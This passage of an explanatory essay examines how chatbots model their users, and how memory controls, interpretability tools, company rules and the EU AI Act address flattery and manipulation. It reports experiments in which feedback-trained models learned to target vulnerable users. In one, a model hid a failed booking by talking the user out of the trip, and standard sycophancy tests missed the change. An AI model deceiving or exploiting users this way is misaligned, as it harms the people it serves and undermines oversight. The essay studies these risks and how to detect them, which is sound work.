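The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm but didn't reliably prevent it. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. This is harder to notice than a missing ticket, which a user will eventually discover, because she may never realize that the chatbot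 talked her out of the trip to hide an error.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were also little help, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety training improved the scores but didn't fix the behavior in the therapy chats.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but not tricks aimed at raters who are lonely or easily impressed. A chatbot that learns from its own users' ratings has access to their messages and perhaps a stored profile. Testers are most likely to find targeting in conversations like those used in training, because these contain the cues the model may have learned, but outside testers don't usually have access to such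 conversations.

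## How can a model's picture of its user be kept open to the user's correction?

A user can reread her conversations with a chatbot, but she usually can't see what it has inferred from them. Suppose Dana's chatbot treats her as an anxious person who can't take bad news. She may be able to find and delete that estimate if it is in a stored profile, but if it exists only in the model's activations, she has to notice a pattern in the answers and guess the cause.

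### Memory controls

By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users see at least part of the information stored about them. ChatGPT's settings listed its saved memories, and users could delete entries or switch the feature off. Claude kept a written summary that users could read and edit, and Gemini had an editable page of saved information. All three also offered a private or temporary chat that added nothing to memory.

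Such lists are useful because ChatGPT creates most of its memories without being asked, as Zannettou found. But deleting an entry may not achieve much, because a chatbot can make the same inference again. If Dana deletes "anxious about money" and then types "I'm so worried about this", the estimate may return within one message. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also didn't delete the memories saved from it. When ChatGPT began drawing on past chats in April 2025, the list didn't show what it had picked up from them.

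OpenAI's Model Spec now has rules for how its models should handle memory. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model, called "GPT" in the version of October 29, 2026, should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. It also mustn't claim to have saved or forgotten something unless it knows that it has.

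GPT should also answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. KIberblick suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalized an answer. This test is easy to run, but a model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer.

### Latent Mirror

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, propose an application that would look inside the model instead of asking it. They call it Latent Mirror. In their example, a user notices that an assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and short walks, and asks why. The application would then:

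1. Find the relevant parts of the user's past conversations.
2. Look for features in the model's activations that go with these recommendations.
3. Suggest what the features represent, in this case a chronic illness, and show the evidence, which is a symptom the user mentioned once in passing.
4. Let the user suppress the features and compare the answers before and after.

This would extend the dashboard that displayed a model's estimates of its users' age and education. It would also cover inferences that no researcher had listed in advance and show where each one came from.

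Latent Mirror is only an idea that nobody has tested on users. Its last step is the most important, because the model may not use the displayed profile when it answers. Huang and colleagues point out that a model screening job applicants may represent an applicant's gender without using it in its recommendation. Similarly, if Dana suppresses "anxious" and still gets the same padded answers, the displayed estimate was not causing the padding.

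Editing a model's picture of its user may also be harder than reading it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two ways of finding directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, one method was better at detection and the other at steering, while for sycophancy the reverse was true. Steering could also change what the language model reported perceiving without changing its behavior to match.

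They studied one small model and didn't look at estimates of users. But a slider that reads and edits along the same direction could move from "anxious" to "calm" while the advice stays mostly the same. A developer would need to check the display against the model's replies, for example by changing each estimate and measuring how often the reply changes as expected.

Even an accurate display may not help people much. Huang and colleagues note that earlier tools that explained AI decisions often had a negligible effect on over-reliance. Explanations worked better when users asked for them or were surprised by something. This favors answering Dana when she asks "why do you keep saying that?" over showing her a permanent panel of gauges.

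A readable profile is also valuable to other people. An advertiser could use the same inferences that let an assistant explain itself to Dana to tailor messages to her, so Huang and colleagues want users to have rights to see, correct, erase and move this data.

### Keeping the profile out of the way

Another safeguard is to use the profile less. In the October 2026 Spec, as quoted by KIberblick, OpenAI tells GPT not to use context "merely because it is available". GPT should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. For example, if a user once told GPT that she was pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

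For factual correction, a developer could go further and split the work between two copies of the model. The first would check Dana's figures without her profile and find that she would lose $70 a day. The second would have the profile and could choose the wording, but could not change the finding.

In the SycoDrift tests, giving the model a user profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, so withholding the profile should reduce such agreement by about the same amount on similar messages, though it wouldn't remove the effect of the user's tone.

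Withholding everything would sometimes make the answer worse. Someone who asks for a marathon training plan needs the model to remember her heart condition. In Kelley and Riedl's experiments, profiles also made models more willing to question how people saw their own problems. The first copy should therefore get facts that affect the right answer, such as Dana's savings, but not her mood or her taste for praise. Somebody still has to sort the entries, and some belong on both lists. "Hates taking risks" is relevant both to how Dana wants to hear the news and to whether she should buy a coffee cart.

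### State the assumption or ask

A model can also tell the user its guess. Under the October 2026 Spec, GPT should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed.

Asking takes the user's time, and models trained to ask questions also ask unnecessary ones. The earlier rule for when to ask used *p* for the chance that a guess is wrong, *L* for the harm if it is, and *c* for the effort of a question. To include stated assumptions, let *s* be the effort of reading one, *m* the chance that the user notices a wrong one, and *r* the effort of correcting it. The expected costs are:

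- Guess silently: *pL*
- State the assumption: *s* + *p*(*mr* + (1 − *m*)*L*)
- Ask: *c*

Suppose a wrong guess wastes an hour, a question takes a minute, reading the assumption takes 0.1 minutes and correcting it takes two. Users notice 80% of wrong assumptions. With these invented figures, the costs in minutes are:

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask |
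|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

It is best to state the assumption when the guess is probably right and to ask when it may well be wrong. The result depends heavily on *m*, which falls if the assumption appears late in a long response. The formula also leaves out any harm a question does beyond the time it takes. In the experiment with faulty shopping advice, for example, people who had answered clarifying questions checked the results less carefully.

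Guesses about a person's state of mind are more awkward to state than guesses about opening days. A user can easily correct "I'm assuming you open every day", but "I'm assuming you can't cope with criticism" is insulting even if it's true. A chatbot could instead say what it plans to do, for example "I'll start with the main problem, unless you'd like the strengths first".

### Rewarding what users endorse later

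These safeguards don't change the model's training. If that training rewards approval, it still encourages the model to act on whatever the user overlooks.

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to benefit users rather than maximize revenue or time on the site that does them no good. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 Spec in which OpenAI warns against optimizing for "immediate approval" and tells GPT to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email.

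According to the same passage, GPT may raise such considerations, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what someone will eventually decide as a decision already made. Otherwise a chatbot could justify frightening Dana out of buying the cart by predicting that she would thank it later.

Later approval is hard to measure. If Dana follows honest advice and doesn't buy the cart, she never sees the loss she avoided and may always wonder whether she missed her chance. If she follows flattering advice and the cart fails, she may blame the weather rather than the advice.

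Follow-up surveys also miss people who drop out, which can skew the results. Suppose a chatbot flatters 100 people into starting businesses, and 40 succeed while 60 lose money. Six months later, 30 of the successful owners answer a survey, but only 10 of those who lost money do. If every successful owner is satisfied and nobody else is, measured satisfaction will be 75%, when the true figure is 40%.

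Influence that changes a person's standards would be hard to detect even with a complete survey. If a chatbot gradually persuades someone to depend on it, that person may sincerely approve of the result. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what kind of influence they want, and their later answers can then be compared with the earlier ones.

An easier substitute is to show raters the consequences before they rate. A rater who sees that the plan loses $70 a day is unlikely to reward a response that calls it "brilliant". This works for a coffee cart, where someone can calculate the loss, but much less well for advice about whether to leave a husband.

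### What the rules cover

OpenAI's rules for its models cover flattery. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews the February 2025 version, in which the rule against sycophancy was a user-level default that a user or developer could explicitly override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false premises, such as Dana's belief that the cart will make $30 a day.

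OpenAI (2025) also committed to letting personalization in its own consumer products override only "guidelines", the weakest kind of rule. Mowshowitz reports that these commitments were unchanged in October 2026. If the sycophancy rule is still a user-level default, a note in ChatGPT's memory that Dana enjoys praise can't justify flattering her, although an explicit request from her could. The commitment doesn't bind other companies that build on OpenAI's models, such as a business that leases coffee carts.

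OpenAI also says it won't allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. That covers a covert campaign aimed at lonely people, but probably not one overenthusiastic comment about a poem.

Anthropic uses its constitution, published in January 2026, to train Claude's values. The constitution tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also rules out white lies, so Claude would have to find something true to say about the overcooked fish. Users can adjust some defaults, for example by asking for harsh feedback. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. This rule is very close to the Openness test.

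Companies' models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as an example. Guo and Wolfe (2026) have since released tests of how well OpenAI's models comply. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

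Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits that description. A harder case would be a user whose profile correctly records that criticism makes her give up.

Some fixes are also narrower than they sound. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice from October 29, 2026 about a ChatGPT update that makes GPT-6 less flattering for users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. The update left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The notice also concerns flattering language, and a chatbot that flatters less can still omit facts the user needs, such as the fee.

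Article 5 of the EU AI Act has legal force, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions:

- The technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behavior, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
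- It leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same thresholds of material distortion and significant harm. These grounds could include being very poor, but they don't include being nervous about a business plan.

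The Act's introductory recitals make the prohibitions somewhat broader than they look, covering harm the company didn't intend and harm that builds up over time. But under the recitals, lawful, common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The table gives a plausible reading of how the rules would apply.

| What the chatbot does | Company rules | Article 5 |
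|---|---|---|
| Overpraises a birthday poem | Violated | Not violated |
| Calls Dana's plan brilliant, but she doesn't buy the cart | Violated | Probably not violated |
| Does the same, and she loses her savings | Violated | Possibly violated, if the praise was a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" technique |
| Follows a leasing company's design to hide the fee from anxious customers, who then lose their savings | Violated | Probably violated |

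Ordinary flattery is therefore mostly a matter for the companies' own rules, which they write, test and can change.

### Scoring understanding and exploitation on the same users

A test of a safeguard should measure both whether it reduces exploitation and whether it makes the model worse at understanding people. Most of the tests described so far measure only one of these. A joint test could give each participant several comparable decisions, such as whether to sign a lease, an insurance policy or a gym contract. The decisions could affect a bonus payment, so that participants don't risk their own money.

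Before each chat, participants would privately record what they believe about the contract, what they want from it and what kind of help they want. The *understanding score* would be the share of these beliefs and wishes that the model identifies correctly. Researchers could get the model's estimates by asking it and by reading its activations. They should also check that the model explains a clause to the participants who misread it and not to the others.

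To measure exploitation, the chatbot would need an incentive that sometimes conflicts with the user's interests, such as a reward for each signature. Researchers would then count bad signatures, meaning contracts that fail the user's own stated criteria, under three conditions:

- H₀: the model has no estimate of the user.
- H₁: the model has an estimate, which the user can't see.
- H₂: the model has the same estimate, and the user can see it.

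The *exploitation score* would be the smaller of H₁ − H₀ and H₁ − H₂, or zero if either is negative. It is high only if the estimate leads to more bad decisions and this effect depends on the user not seeing the estimate. The figures below are invented.

| Chatbot | Understanding | H₀ | H₁ | H₂ | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects what the user has misread | 80% | 30% | 12% | 13% | 0 |
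| Takes advantage of what the user has misread | 80% | 30% | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Calls every contract brilliant | 20% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The first two chatbots understand people equally well, so a test of understanding alone couldn't distinguish them. The third does a lot of damage without exploiting any particular person's beliefs, so sycophancy needs its own score. That score should include cases in which the user is right, as in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples in the data Bajwa and Poesio used.

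H₀ is the hardest condition to create, because a chatbot starts forming estimates of the user as soon as they type. Researchers could remove the profile and give the model a neutral summary of the question, or steer its estimate toward an average user, but it would still have some estimate either way. In H₂, people may distrust any chatbot that tells them it has been modeling them. Also showing the estimates behind honest replies would let researchers measure how much of the drop comes from that general unease.

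The sample also has to include enough vulnerable people. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. At that rate, a random sample of 200 people would contain about four such users, far too few to measure an effect. Researchers would have to recruit more people from groups that might be at risk and report those groups' scores separately.
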